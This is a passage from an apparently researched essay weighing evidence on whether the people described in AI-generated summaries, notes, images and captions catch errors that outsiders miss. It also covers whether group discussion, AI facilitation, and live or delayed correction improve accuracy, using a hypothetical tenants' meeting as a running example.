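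But experts can catch some of these errors too. Before Thieme and colleagues began their project, two disability experts at Microsoft reviewed images generated from 662 prompts covering ten main types of disability. They found particularly high rates of defects in pictures of people with dwarfism and of people who are blind or have low vision, which is partly why the researchers chose to work with those two groups. Someone who knows what a Braille display looks like can tell that a picture showing a sheet of paper instead is wrong, whether or not they read Braille.

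The main study went beyond checking for errors. Over three months, three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States, defined what a good image of their members would look like. At each one, a staff member or founder led the work, consulted members and assembled a library of images. The project lead at the Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments had trouble finding a picture online that didn't show the familiar white man with sunglasses, cane and guide dog. He chose a picture of two girls in school uniform using digital Braille devices.

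Both pictures could be accurate, since some blind people are white men with guide dogs. The problem is that such pictures appear too often, which nobody can see by checking one image at a time. A Kenyan teacher of blind children would quickly notice that none of the pictures looked like the pupils. An expert could also find the pattern if someone thought to count the pictures.

All three leads tended to choose pictures that challenged a stereotype, which is a sensible way to build a library but a different standard from accuracy. The lead at the American organisation, which represents people with dwarfism, discussed a picture of strangers staring. When the researchers asked whether AI might show a more accepting world, she was open to it but still wanted some pictures to include the staring, because it was true to life. Another member might reasonably mark the same picture as demeaning. Thieme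 and colleagues also removed clearly offensive images before asking the leads to rate any AI output, and the study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it cannot show how many faults each group would have caught.

### When the record is enough

In a 2025 review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Nathan Matias and Megan Price made a broader case for involving the people affected, arguing that public participation can make AI research more accurate as well as fairer. Price runs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights violations. Her summary for HRDAG, *The Data are Clear*, lists five parts of research that participation can improve: equipoise, explanation, measurement, inference and interpretation. The review draws on research about participatory science and on case studies from healthcare, policing and social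 media.

Her main example concerns complaints against the Chicago police. For years, the department published only its own summaries of complaints. After a court ordered it to release the full text in 2020, the Invisible Institute, a Chicago journalism organisation, recruited hundreds of volunteers to read and categorise the complaints. A data scientist and the institute's data director then trained a model on the volunteers' categories and used it to categorise the rest. They found that the department had often played down serious complaints, labelling some incidents that volunteers classed as rape or sexual assault as something more routine, such as an improper search. The volunteers also noticed many complaints that the police had not responded to a missing person report. Those complaints led to a separate investigation that won a Pulitzer Prize.

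This case is good evidence for checking summaries against their sources, but weaker evidence that the people described have special knowledge. The volunteers were members of the public, and most of them had presumably not made any of the complaints. They needed the text, time to read it and no loyalty to the department. A trained outsider with the same text could have seen that a description of rape did not belong under "search". Price is also a co-author and advocate of the approach, and "public participation" covers far more than review by the people described.

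Sorting the evidence by fault gives inside knowledge a narrower role than its supporters tend to claim, though an important one.

| Fault | What insiders add | What a record can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure, date or test result | Little, if the reviewer has the source; otherwise a reason to look | Nearly always the whole question |
| Invented event or habit | Immediate certainty that it is false | Whether anyone mentioned it, if a recording exists |
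| Wrong speaker or misquotation | Recognition of voices and of their own words | The words, and the speaker if the voices are labelled |
| Local phrase, gesture or face | The meaning, and often the suspicion that there is one | Very little |
| Missing context | A view of what matters to the people concerned | That the material is missing, but not whether it belongs |
| Stereotype | Knowledge of the ordinary cases that the output leaves out | How often a pattern appears, once someone names it |

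The evidence that the people described see errors outsiders miss is strongest for errors about local meaning and for invented facts about a person's own life. However, the evidence on local meaning comes from two Chicagoans, and nobody has verified most of the reports of invented facts. The evidence is weaker for missing context, because the people in the newspaper surveys had their own reasons to want more included. A trained reviewer with the documents should catch wrong figures about as well as the people described.

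An outside checker also needs a record of the visit, and nobody recorded most of the visits that Bell's patients complained about. An AI scribe routinely makes a recording, which could let a checker confirm many complaints that used to rest on the patient's word alone. But some of the Dutch patients worried about whether the practice deleted its transcripts immediately, and a clinic that does so to protect their privacy also removes the evidence a checker would need.

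### Mistakes that insiders make

Insiders also make some errors by accident. In interviews, the Chicago community members admitted they had sometimes clicked the wrong label. On average, they had labelled the entire set within about 48 hours of receiving it, and Patton and colleagues suggest that the time they spent labelling may explain these slips. A second pass would probably catch most of them.

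Familiarity can also cause errors. In 185 of the Chicago tweets, the picture contained a joint. When the two groups disagreed about whether such a tweet showed substance use, the students almost always said yes and the community members said no. The community members may have known that the joint was incidental to the tweet, or found it too ordinary to mention. If the label was supposed to cover any visible drug, the students, who were the outsiders, were right.

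People also judge errors by who made them. Porlezza and colleagues cite an early study in which people named in news stories were less critical of reporters they knew personally. They also seldom blamed themselves. When asked why errors had occurred, Americans cited the reporter's lack of understanding for 25.9% of the faulty stories and wrong information they had given for 0.9%. The second figure is hard to believe. A tenant who gave the wrong date for a leak might sincerely report an accurate summary as mistaken.

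Some people in an affected group are less likely than others to notice or report a fault. In Bell's survey, people with no education beyond high school were 43% less likely to report a serious mistake than those with a four-year degree, after adjusting for age, health, the number of notes read and other differences. People who mainly spoke a language other than English or Spanish at home were 40% less likely to do so than English speakers. Their notes probably weren't that much more accurate. Some British doctors who use AI scribes saw more errors with such patients, so patients whose notes contain more errors may be less likely to report them. A low number of complaints from a group is therefore poor evidence that its records are accurate.

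The same person can have both training and inside knowledge. In Bell's survey, 30.9% of readers who worked in health care had found a mistake in their own notes, compared with 19.4% of other readers. The health care workers may have read more notes or felt more confident about challenging a doctor. But they could also follow the abbreviations, knew what the notes should contain, and remembered what had happened at the visit.

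## Does discussion make reviewers more accurate?

The people described also make mistakes, so they will sometimes disagree about whether a line is wrong. For example, the treasurer says the charge will rise by £15, but a tenant is sure she heard £50. The software inspection experiments mostly tested whether meetings help people find errors, and the meetings usually didn't help. Here someone has already found the doubtful line, and the question is whether discussing it leads the group to the right answer.

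Annotation experiments are a good test of this. Some labelling tasks have official rules, so researchers can count how many people end up with the right label.

### Two rounds of chat

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, recruited 316 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. One task was to decide whether product reviews were sarcastic. The other was to decide whether a sentence stated that a particular person had lived or died in a particular place. Sarcasm has no agreed definition, but official guidelines gave a correct answer for 25 of the 40 sentences about people and places. The procedure had five steps:

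1. Each person labelled ten items alone, rated their own confidence and highlighted the words that supported their choice.
2. Software formed groups of three in which two people had given one answer and the third had given the other. Some groups shrank to two when a member dropped out.
3. The group discussed the item in a timed text chat, under invented names such as "Joyful Joliot". Everyone had to write at least one comment explaining their label.
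4. An hour later, the group returned for a second timed round, and everyone had to comment at least once more.
5. Each person then privately chose a final label or marked the item "irresolvable". Nobody saw the others' final answers until the next stage.

The researchers scored each person's answers on the factual task using F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a person's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that the person answered "yes" to.

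F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Someone who says yes to ten sentences and is right about six has a precision of 0.6. If yes was the correct answer for eight sentences in total, that person's recall is 0.75 and their F1 is about 0.67.

F1 scores were significantly higher after discussion. To find out why, Schaekermann and colleagues ran two smaller versions without chat. In one, 24 people looked at their answers again. In the other, 26 people saw how the rest of their group had voted and then reconsidered. Neither version produced a detectable improvement, and the people who had talked did significantly better than both groups. So the benefit seems to come from the reasons people gave each other, not from a second look or from learning that others disagreed. If so, showing the tenants how many people had marked each line would not help them much. But with so few people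 in the two smaller versions, a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

The scoring may also slightly overstate how much discussion improves accuracy. It left out every answer that people changed to "irresolvable", so if they did this mainly for sentences they had got wrong, their scores would rise without anyone having learned the right answer.

About half of the groups that started with a two-to-one split ended with the majority's label. The rest included both groups that stayed divided and groups that the dissenter won over. Schaekermann and colleagues take this as evidence that their procedure discouraged people from just following the majority. That may be right, but if Mrs Petrie's neighbours stay divided about who made the remark about the lift, the summary is still wrong even though she has held her ground. The procedure also protected dissenters with invented names and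 private final answers, which people don't have when they speak up in a room full of neighbours.

The researchers were surprised to find that groups whose members wrote similar amounts were less likely to agree, and less likely to be right when they did. Perhaps in the successful groups one member understood the rule and did most of the explaining, or perhaps difficult items made everybody write more. The analysis can't separate these explanations, but it gives a reason to doubt that equal speaking time makes a group more accurate. A chair might still want to divide the time equally because it is fair.

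Groups were less likely to settle a disagreement when members blamed it on a vague definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. When they did settle it, their answer was less likely to be right if members thought the item needed more expertise than they had. For example, tenants could discuss at length what a service charge legally covers and still agree on a wrong answer.

Agreement also doesn't show that there was a right answer. Allowing for such differences, groups settled disputes over sarcasm about as often as disputes over facts.

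### Written arguments and live arguments

People can also exchange reasons without meeting. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) used sentences about where people had lived, chosen because earlier annotators had found them hard. The rules are less obvious than they sound, since holding national office counts as evidence of having lived in a country but working in a place does not. Each worker answered a question, wrote a justification, and read an argument for the opposite answer that someone else had written earlier. The worker could then change their answer.

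People who only answered the questions were right 59% of the time. Those who also had to justify their answers were right 66% of the time, rising to 71% after they saw opposing arguments. More than half of the gain therefore came before they read anyone else's view. A tenant could get that part of the benefit by filling in a box marked "why do you think this is wrong?" However, Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out that the two groups of workers differed to begin with. The researchers had also picked the opposing arguments from the most accurate workers in an earlier run, whereas a housing association would not know in advance which tenants' arguments to show.

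Bad arguments can persuade people too. In an early version of the system, almost as many workers abandoned a right answer after reading a bad argument as corrected a wrong one after reading a good one. When the researchers then wrote the arguments themselves, workers changed their answers 46% of the time, compared with 20% when they read other workers' arguments, but the changes were no more likely to be correct.

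To reduce this problem, Drapeau and colleagues looked separately at workers who wrote in more complex language, as measured by a standard readability formula. These workers improved from 63% to 78%. Using this filter on tenants would be a mistake, because it would exclude people who write plainly or in a second language, even though they may know exactly what was said at the meeting.

The most useful comparison is with spending the same money on more workers who answer separately. Deciding by majority vote gave 58% accuracy, and a statistical method that gives more weight to reliable workers raised this to 64%. The full system, with written arguments and the language filter, reached 84%. Extra votes added almost nothing because most people misunderstood the same sentences. Keeping every tenant's mark is a good way to find doubtful lines, but a vote on those lines will fail if most voters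 share a misunderstanding.

In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) tested whether live argument works better than written argument. Their system paired people who had given different answers and let them argue by text chat for as long as they found it useful. It could then pair them with someone else, so a person who had changed their mind could persuade others. On 23 questions about where people had lived, individual accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points among the 38 people who argued live and by 6.8 among the 12 who used MicroTalk, the written method.

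Chen and colleagues also tried a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers. Twelve people improved from 66.7% to 98.8%, although there was no comparison group. A practice question shows why discussion might work so well. Players must choose whichever of "business", "card" or "knot" relates to "suit" or "tie" but not to "corporation" or "speed". Business goes with corporation, and a knot is a unit of speed, so the answer is card. Few people see this immediately, but almost anyone can recognise the answer once someone explains it. The caretaker's shoogly peg is similar, since one tenant can explain the phrase to a newcomer in a sentence.

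Participants in the live version first had to pass a test on the rules and take a lesson in recognising good arguments. The rules about where people had lived had short names so that participants could cite them quickly. Untrained tenants might argue less well.

Live argument also takes much longer, averaging 225 seconds of a worker's time per discussion, compared with 14 seconds to read and respond to a written argument. Even after allowing for cost, Chen and colleagues found that live argument made combined answers five percentage points more accurate. At the same pace, the tenants would need about 15 minutes to discuss the four faults in their summary.

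### One reviewer and a questioning AI

An AI model could perhaps replace the other person in the discussion. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025), 133 people each labelled one product review and one sentence from Schaekermann's material, then discussed both items with Claude 3 Haiku, a small and now outdated model from Anthropic. The researchers told the model to ask questions, point out gaps in the person's reasoning and avoid bringing in outside knowledge. After the discussion, people could change their labels.

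On the factual sentences, the people who talked to the AI had a final accuracy of 64.79%, compared with 48.86% for the earlier live groups. This difference is not clear evidence that the AI worked better, because the two figures come from different studies with different participants, pay and procedures. The people who talked to the AI were also more accurate before they started, at 53.52% against 47.16%. Their result rests on only 71 answers, of which 38 were right before the conversation and 46 afterwards, while the figure for the live groups covers 1,003 answers.

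The earlier figure also understates what discussion achieved, because it includes sentences that people never discussed. Schaekermann and colleagues sent people to the chat only when they disagreed, and answers that nobody discussed had little reason to change. This probably helps to explain why the rise here is less than two percentage points, although Schaekermann and colleagues found a significant improvement in F1 in the same data.

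Khadar and colleagues also had no group that only wrote down its reasons. The MicroTalk results suggest that writing down reasons could, by itself, account for much of the improvement.

The published figures make it possible to separate the sentences by their correct answer.

| Share of answers that were right | With the AI, before | With the AI, after | Live groups, before | Live groups, after |
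|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 54% | 65% | 47% | 49% |
| Correct answer was yes | 69% | 65% | 91% | 94% |
| Correct answer was no | 44% | 64% | 32% | 33% |

The AI improved accuracy only on sentences where the right answer was no. On the others, people did worse by a single answer. Either better reasoning or a greater reluctance to say yes could produce this pattern. Khadar and colleagues report that the model sometimes told people, wrongly, that a sentence had to state the relationship explicitly, but that it more often corrected their misunderstandings of the task. The model may well have helped, but a fair test would randomly assign people to talk to the AI, talk to each other or write out their reasons alone.

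The same data suggest that Schaekermann's decision to leave out "irresolvable" answers had a limited effect. On the factual task, people changed only about 3% of their labels to "irresolvable", although this figure also includes items nobody discussed.

An AI that asks questions can help a tenant think about what she heard. Without a reliable record of the meeting, it cannot tell her what the treasurer said, but another tenant might remember.

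### Facts that only one member knows

One of the main reasons to hold a joint review is to pool what different people remember. Psychologists have studied this pooling with a task called a hidden profile, in which each group member has facts the others lack and the group can find the best option only by combining them.

Suppose three tenants have to decide which repair the summary should list first. All three know the same two good reasons to choose the lift. Each also knows one good reason to choose the damp, which the other two don't know. With two reasons for the lift and one for the damp, each tenant would vote for the lift. If they shared everything they knew, they would have three reasons for the damp and two for the lift.

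The tenants could get this right by talking, but not by voting separately. However, groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows, partly because a widely known fact has more people who might mention it. If each tenant has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three has a 78% chance of coming up, compared with 40% for a fact known to only one.

Other habits make the problem worse. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) explains that people tend to share facts that support the option they already prefer, while some members say little or nothing. Groups may also settle on an early favourite. When somebody does mention a private fact, listeners tend to discount it if it contradicts their preference, according to earlier research cited in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026). Listeners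 also find information more persuasive when another member confirms it, and nobody else can confirm a fact that only one person knows.

Alsobay and colleagues tested whether a facilitator could help. They put 1,475 people into 281 groups and gave each group ten minutes to choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. There were ten facts about each city, which together favoured Eldoron, but each of the five decision-makers in a group saw a selection that favoured Myloria. Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message encouraging them to share information. Others had a facilitator, either a person without special training or an AI running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Neither kind of facilitator knew the facts about the cities.

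The AI facilitator got people to share more facts. Its groups mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help. In 61% of its groups, every member contributed at least one new fact, compared with 39% of groups without help. But only 23% of its groups chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of groups without help, a difference that chance could explain.

A lack of shared facts cannot fully explain why groups chose the wrong city. Alsobay and colleagues worked out which city each group would have chosen by adding up the good and bad points its members mentioned. Eldoron, the best city, would have won in 60% of the groups without help and 63% of the groups helped by the AI. Many groups had therefore heard enough to find the best city and still chose another. Their decisions were more closely related to what they had heard about Myloria, the city that everyone had reason to prefer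 at the start.

The same could happen to the ground-floor tenants. A good chair might get them to mention the damp, but the other 27 might still think the lift was the only repair worth putting in the summary.

### A facilitator that did improve decisions

Córdova and colleagues reported a more encouraging result. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each member saw six ratings per candidate, four that the whole group saw and two that were private. Some groups had an AI facilitator that wrote to everyone in the shared chat. In others, each member had an AI assistant that wrote to them privately.

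Both versions used OpenAI's GPT-5 and could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. After each new message, the model scored how useful each action would be from 0 to 100, and the system intervened only if the highest score was above 70. The model was not given the candidates' ratings or told which candidate was best.

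| Type of help | Groups that unanimously chose the best candidate | Private facts mentioned about that candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 1.7 |
| Private assistant for each member | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 1.9 |
| Shared facilitator | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 2.3 |

The two kinds of help were equally successful but may have worked differently. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned significantly more private facts about the best candidate than groups without help. Groups with private assistants did not, though they spent less of their discussion repeating what everyone knew. Córdova and colleagues suggest that these groups made better use of the facts they did hear. For example, an assistant might have reminded its user of a point the user had been inclined to dismiss. The evidence for this is exploratory, and the difference in private facts between the two kinds of help was not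 significant.

A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and both kinds of AI help made unanimous votes much more likely. Some of the gain may therefore come from persuading a third member to join two who were already right.

Several differences could explain why AI help improved decisions in this experiment but not in the one about cities. Córdova's facilitator used a newer model, worked with smaller groups and could argue against an emerging consensus. The experiment about cities also gave everyone facts that favoured the same wrong answer, so people had little reason to question it. Córdova's participants had facts that pointed to different candidates, so they had something to argue about from the start. This fits the annotation experiments, in which the researchers deliberately brought together people who disagreed.

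### Liking the discussion

People can enjoy a discussion and feel that it went well without becoming more accurate. In the experiment about cities, groups rated their own success highly even though most had chosen the wrong city. Córdova's participants preferred the shared facilitator to the private assistants on seven of eight questions, but the number of correct decisions was the same with both. After talking to Khadar's AI, people were "very sure" of 85% of their labels across both tasks, up from 58%, but about a third of their final answers on the factual sentences were still wrong.

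Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied this gap in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, using a task with no right answer. Across two studies, 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide real donations, totaling $7,200, among charities. Each discussion lasted up to five minutes. The first study compared three AI models as facilitators, and the second compared two styles of AI facilitation against having no facilitator.

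AI facilitation did not significantly increase agreement within groups, because most groups already agreed closely by the end of their first discussion and had little room to improve. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. The transcripts don't support this, since people's shares of the conversation were about as unequal as before and they sent slightly fewer messages, about 14 per discussion instead of 15.

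The facilitators also seem to have influenced where the money went. In the second study, groups with a facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women less than groups without one, by 5.5 percentage points with one style of facilitator and 3.8 points with the other. After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggested that the AI's summaries repeated unusual proposals and so made them seem more important. They did not design the study to detect such shifts, so another study should test whether the result replicates.

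If it does, a tenants' association should think carefully before letting the system that drafted the summary also chair the discussion of it. The system could make the error about the loose coat hook harder to remove by repeating it in every recap, and the tenants might still say afterward that everyone had been heard.

### When discussion is likely to help

The evidence on discussion is most favourable when people have already answered alone, disagree, and can point to something that settles the question, such as a rule, a document or an explanation that others can recognise as right. Committing to an answer first may be important. Drapeau and colleagues showed workers arguments for both sides before they answered, and this made them no more likely to be right.

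The £50 meets these conditions if somebody has brought the housing association's letter. The coat hook also meets them if someone in the room knows the phrase and says so. Mrs Petrie's remark is harder because, without a recording, she can offer her neighbours only her word about what she said, and they may discount it for the same reason groups discount private facts. The damp is closer to the sarcasm task, because no rule sets how many complaints a problem needs before it belongs in a one-page summary. The tenants could agree to leave the damp out and sincerely believe they had dealt with the question.

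No group in these experiments judged a portrayal of itself. Members labelled other people's sentences, compared cities and job candidates, or gave money to charities. Nearly all were strangers who met online, and a wrong answer cost them at most a small bonus. Tenants would know far more about the subject, which should make their arguments better. But they would also care how they came across and have to face one another the next day. No experiment here shows whether people in that position would still change their minds for good reasons.

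## Is it better to correct an output live or later?

The tenants could argue about the £50 before they leave the room, or they could meet a week later with a printed summary. The same people would discuss it either way, so any difference in what they caught would come from the timing. No available study compares the two. To test this fairly, researchers would plant the same kinds of error in the summaries of many meetings, randomly assign each meeting to review the same night or a week later, and count the corrections. They would also have to record who turned up, because only people who attend the review can make corrections.

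One reason to correct an output live is that people still remember what was said. Mrs Petrie's neighbours heard her remark about the lift an hour ago, and in a week they may remember only that she sounded reasonable. Some errors also concern what a speaker meant, which a transcript may leave open but the speaker can usually settle in a sentence. Khairy and colleagues describe meeting assistants that reported tentative discussions as firm decisions, gave people tasks that nobody had assigned, and credited speakers with the wrong reasons for their views. Early correction also stops an error before anyone acts on it. Once the housing association has read that the charge is going up by £50, a correction has to reach everyone who saw the first version.

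Waiting gives people time to read the page twice, find the association's letter and think about whether the damp belongs in the summary. They can also object in private, without interrupting the meeting. Software developers seem to need time to review work too. Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025) observed ten developers thinking aloud through 34 reviews of program changes in *Code Review as Decision-Making*. The developers worked out the context and purpose of a change before analysing it and deciding whether they needed more information. Tenants already know the context, so they can probably skip some of this, but they may still need the letter.

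Correcting an output later can mean waiting hours rather than a week. Heander and colleagues cite research at Google in which the median change passed review in under four hours.

### A live correction, step by step

Suppose the notetaker shows its draft twenty minutes before the Glasgow meeting ends. Correcting the £50 takes five steps:

1. The draft appears on a screen that everyone can read.
2. The treasurer objects that the charge will go up by £15.
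3. Other tenants respond. One is sure she heard £50, and another reads out the association's letter.
4. The chair changes the figure, and everyone sees the new text.
5. The system saves the old wording, the new wording, the treasurer's name and the reason for the change.

The draft can distort what people think they remember as soon as it appears. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful and who did not consider themselves especially trusting of AI. The study did not look at meetings, but a tenant who only half remembers the figure could easily settle on £50 after seeing it on screen.

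People also have nothing in the draft to point at when it leaves something out, as with the damp. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (2026) used an automated evaluator to find faults in AI summaries. The most common accuracy problem was unsupported additions, and the most common coverage problem was omissions, with about 2,200 missing points in 680 evaluations.

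Some displays are incomplete by design. He and colleagues show meeting participants a running summary, but they allow the model to leave things out and instruct it to ignore short replies such as "I agree". This is reasonable for a system that only checks who is speaking, but in a discussion of a higher service charge, "I agree" may be the most important thing a tenant says.

Someone then has to object, which may be easier when a machine wrote the draft. Users of *MeetMap* (2025), a system that turns an online meeting into a map of linked notes, found it easier to change AI-written notes than a colleague's because it felt less intrusive. That advantage probably shrinks when the real disagreement is between two neighbours.

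When others correct a caption, they can replace what the speaker meant with their own guess. In *EvolveCaptions*, Wu and Jain (2025) tested a captioning system that tries to prevent this. A hearing partner can replace a wrong word or flag a doubtful one, and the deaf or hard-of-hearing speaker can approve the change, revise it or restore the original. Some speakers still worried that a partner's correction could distort their meaning. They disagreed about whom to trust with corrections. One wanted somebody who had known her for five or ten years, another suggested other deaf and hard-of-hearing people, and a third preferred professional captioners.

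### When the whole summary changes

Correcting one line can change the others if the system rewrites the whole text each time. Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) describe running into this problem in *Ethics Training Agents*, while building a system in which students discuss the ethics of a new technology with each other and with AI participants. An AI facilitator, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, posts summaries on a board beside the chat. At first it summarised the entire discussion from scratch each time. It dropped ideas people had raised, added ideas nobody had raised, and changed the summary so drastically that participants had trouble following the discussion.

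The designers changed the system to process one idea at a time and add an entry only if the board had nothing similar. Because participants often clarified their earlier ideas, the system also checked for existing entries that needed revising. To save time, it did this work in batches at the end of each phase instead of after every message. Seo and colleagues noticed the problem during development and did not measure how much the new method helped.

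Their solution carries some risk for a tenants' meeting. If the board already has an entry about repairs, the check for similar ideas might merge the complaint about damp into it. The facilitator also passed at most eight problems to the next stage, partly based on whether a problem kept coming up, so a complaint from three people out of thirty could easily be left out. For a one-page summary, it would be simpler to lock every line except the one under discussion.

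The last step is to log the change, since otherwise the old figure could return with the next update. Gerrit, the code review tool that Heander's developers used, keeps successive versions of a change. Developers can't merge the change into the main program until the author or the reviewer has marked each comment as resolved. The tenants' system could similarly hold back the summary while somebody's question about the damp was still open.

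A log should also include the reason for each change. Asthana and colleagues studied seven Microsoft employees, who had consistent reasons for adding to an AI recap or editing it, but widely varying reasons for deleting lines. A deleted line may have been false, or just unimportant to the person who deleted it.

### Accuracy and attention in live captioning

Captions provide the clearest measurements of live correction, because researchers can compare each word with what the speaker said. The usual measure is the word error rate:

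word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*, asked 60 German speakers, mostly computer science students, to correct captions in groups of three while a ten-minute science video played. They could not pause the video or talk to one another. The captions began with an error rate of 9.3%, or about 128 errors in 1,381 words. All 20 groups improved the captions, and the average error rate fell by about a third, to 6.2%, or about 86 errors.

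The researchers also tried different ways of dividing the work, two of which gave some editors a short delay.

| How the three editors worked | Average error rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| All at once, with no division of the text | 6.2% |
| With the audio arriving live, 10 seconds late and 20 seconds late | 6.5% |
| Taking turns on separate passages | 6.3% |
| Two taking turns, and a third proofreading 10 seconds behind | 5.8% |

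These differences could easily be due to chance, as each average comes from only five groups. Nobody can look up a letter in 20 seconds, so we also can't learn much from the result about waiting a day. Kuhn and colleagues held separate focus groups with 25 deaf and hard-of-hearing people, who strongly preferred captions with minimal delay because they often combine reading with listening or lip-reading. A meeting summary can wait, since most people don't need it until the meeting is over.

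The main drawback of correcting the captions was that it took attention away from the video. Editors answered an average of 4 questions about the video correctly, compared with 5.5 for 15 people who only watched it. On a standard workload scale from 0 to 100, editing scored 44 and watching scored 13. Thirty-three editors said they could not follow the content at all while they worked. The people who only watched had no captions, so reading captions may account for some of the gap. Kuhn and colleagues still conclude that captions need dedicated editors who are not part of the audience.

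That makes review by the people described awkward. The treasurer can't check the notes for errors while answering questions about the service charge, and if she edits instead, the meeting has no treasurer to answer them. Stopping to check the notes after each agenda item would avoid this but make the meeting longer.

Kuhn's editors were also correcting a stranger's speech. Wu and Jain came closer to a conversation by pairing 12 deaf or hard-of-hearing speakers with hearing partners. Each speaker read aloud five scripts of about 600 words, and the partner corrected the captions for the first four. Before correction, the captions had a median error rate of 49.5%, or nearly 300 errors per script. Partners made an average of only 18 edits or flags per script, so most of the errors probably remained, even though one edit could cover several words. Some partners coped by concentrating on repeated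 mistakes, and one flagged doubtful words first and then went back to fix them.

By the fifth script, retraining the captioning model had reduced the median error rate to 34.5%. This improvement does not show how well the partners corrected the text. After each of the first four scripts, the speaker recorded short sentences containing words the system had got wrong, and these recordings, about five minutes of speech in total, were used to retrain the model. Live correction can therefore improve later captions as well as fix the current ones, though this is worth the effort only for people who will use the system again.

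The participants read from scripts, so the study can't show what correction does to an ordinary conversation. One partner expected correcting captions during a conversation to be distracting, but thought it worthwhile if it helped the system recognise a friend's voice. Both speakers and partners were more willing to make the effort for work meetings than for casual talk. In *Easier or Harder, Depending on Who the Hearing Person Is*, McDonnell, Moon and colleagues (2023) worked with four established groups of deaf, hard-of-hearing and hearing people, who were interested in a way to flag confusing captions. However, McDonnell and colleagues cite research in which deaf and hard-of-hearing readers consistently preferred captions without error markings because the markings were distracting. Flags on a shared screen could therefore make the captions harder to use for the people who depend on them.

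### AI notes that people see as they talk

Asthana's recaps came from an earlier generation of tools and appeared after the meeting. A small language model picked out the key points, and another model then summarised them. More recent systems show people AI notes while they are still talking.

*MeetMap*'s users compared its live map with a shared document that received periodic AI summaries. They found the map more helpful for keeping track of the meeting and felt that the summaries lagged too far behind the conversation. In *EchoMind* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), four teams discussed product designs, once with an editable live map and once with an automatic summary document. The map did more to clarify people's thinking and improve the discussion. But when people looked back over what they had covered, they relied more on how the map connected the issues than on the content of each entry.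 This is a reason to doubt that people will check notes just because the notes are visible, since a tenant could use the summary all evening to follow the agenda and never notice the wrong figure.

AI summaries can also affect the discussion. *Enhancing qualitative inquiry* (Chen, Wang and Chang, 2025) compared online focus groups that had a human moderator, AI summaries with human oversight, or AI summaries without it. All the groups discussed virtual influencers (computer-generated characters with social media followings). Groups with a human moderator gave the most emotionally rich and detailed responses. Groups with supervised AI summaries reached comparable depth, while groups with unsupervised summaries showed slightly lower engagement and richness.

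Human oversight may therefore protect the conversation as well as the record. But the experiment compared what people said in the groups and didn't count the errors that someone removed from the summaries. The studies of live maps mainly measured how useful people found the notes. They give some reason to put a draft on screen during the meeting, but don't show how many of its errors the people in the room would catch.

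### Who replies later

When researchers send people material to check afterwards, many never reply. The table combines the figures from Hagens, Birt and Alami with those from two other studies, *Digital Health Needs of Women With Postpartum Depression* and *Understanding changes and stability in the long-term use of technologies by seniors*.

| Who did the checking | What they checked | How many took part |
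|---|---|---|
| Women in a study of postpartum depression | The transcript of their focus group | 7 of 31 (23%) |
| Health policy interviewees (Hagens) | Their own transcript | 22 of 51 (43%) |
| People with melanoma (Birt) | A posted summary of themes | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Software company staff (Alami) | A report, then an interview | 12 of 21 (57%) |
| Older people living at home | The researchers' interpretations, during a home visit | 25 of 33 (76%) |

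Delay alone can't explain these differences. The older people had their visits after the third round of a long study, yet everyone took part except three who had died, three who had health problems and two who had lost contact. A personal visit is probably much harder to ignore than an email, but it would be an expensive way to check the minutes of a tenants' meeting.

Long delays can also be hard on people. In *Exploring right ventricular function applicability in a prediction model*, the plan for a study of premature babies, researchers return interview transcripts to parents within one or two weeks. They decided against returning their analysis, which would not be ready for several months. They expected to lose contact with some parents by then, and did not want to take up the others' time or remind them of a distressing period.

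Video can make a delayed check easier to complete. In *Updating and Advancing Member-Checking Methods*, Schafer and Phillippi (2025) put a video summary of their preliminary findings inside an online survey and emailed it to participants, who could watch and respond when it suited them. Schafer and Phillippi report a good response rate and rich feedback, and say the method encouraged reflection that deepened their analysis. This is a single study, so it doesn't show that video works better than a meeting. A two-minute recording of someone reading the summary aloud might help the Glasgow tenants who find a page of text difficult.

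Researchers can also combine the two approaches. *Understanding the child and adolescent eating disorder treatment experiences of autistic people* describes offering participants their transcripts, discussing the early analysis with a small group, and then sending everyone the findings in writing and on video.

A later check only works if the person responds, so response rates and accuracy should be measured separately. Suppose Mrs Petrie has a 60% chance of spotting the misplaced remark on the screen during live review and a 90% chance if she reads the summary at home. If there is only a 50% chance that she will open the email, the later check catches the error 45% of the time, so live review does better here even though she reads less carefully.

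The gap narrows when several people could catch the same fault. If each of the three ground-floor tenants has the same chances of noticing that the damp is missing, and they act independently, at least one will notice it 94% of the time live and 83% of the time later.

### Second thoughts

People who check a text later often want to change things that weren't wrong. Most of the changes Hagens's interviewees made to their transcripts reworded, added to or removed what they had said. Counting every change as a caught error would make delayed review seem to catch about six times as many errors as it did.

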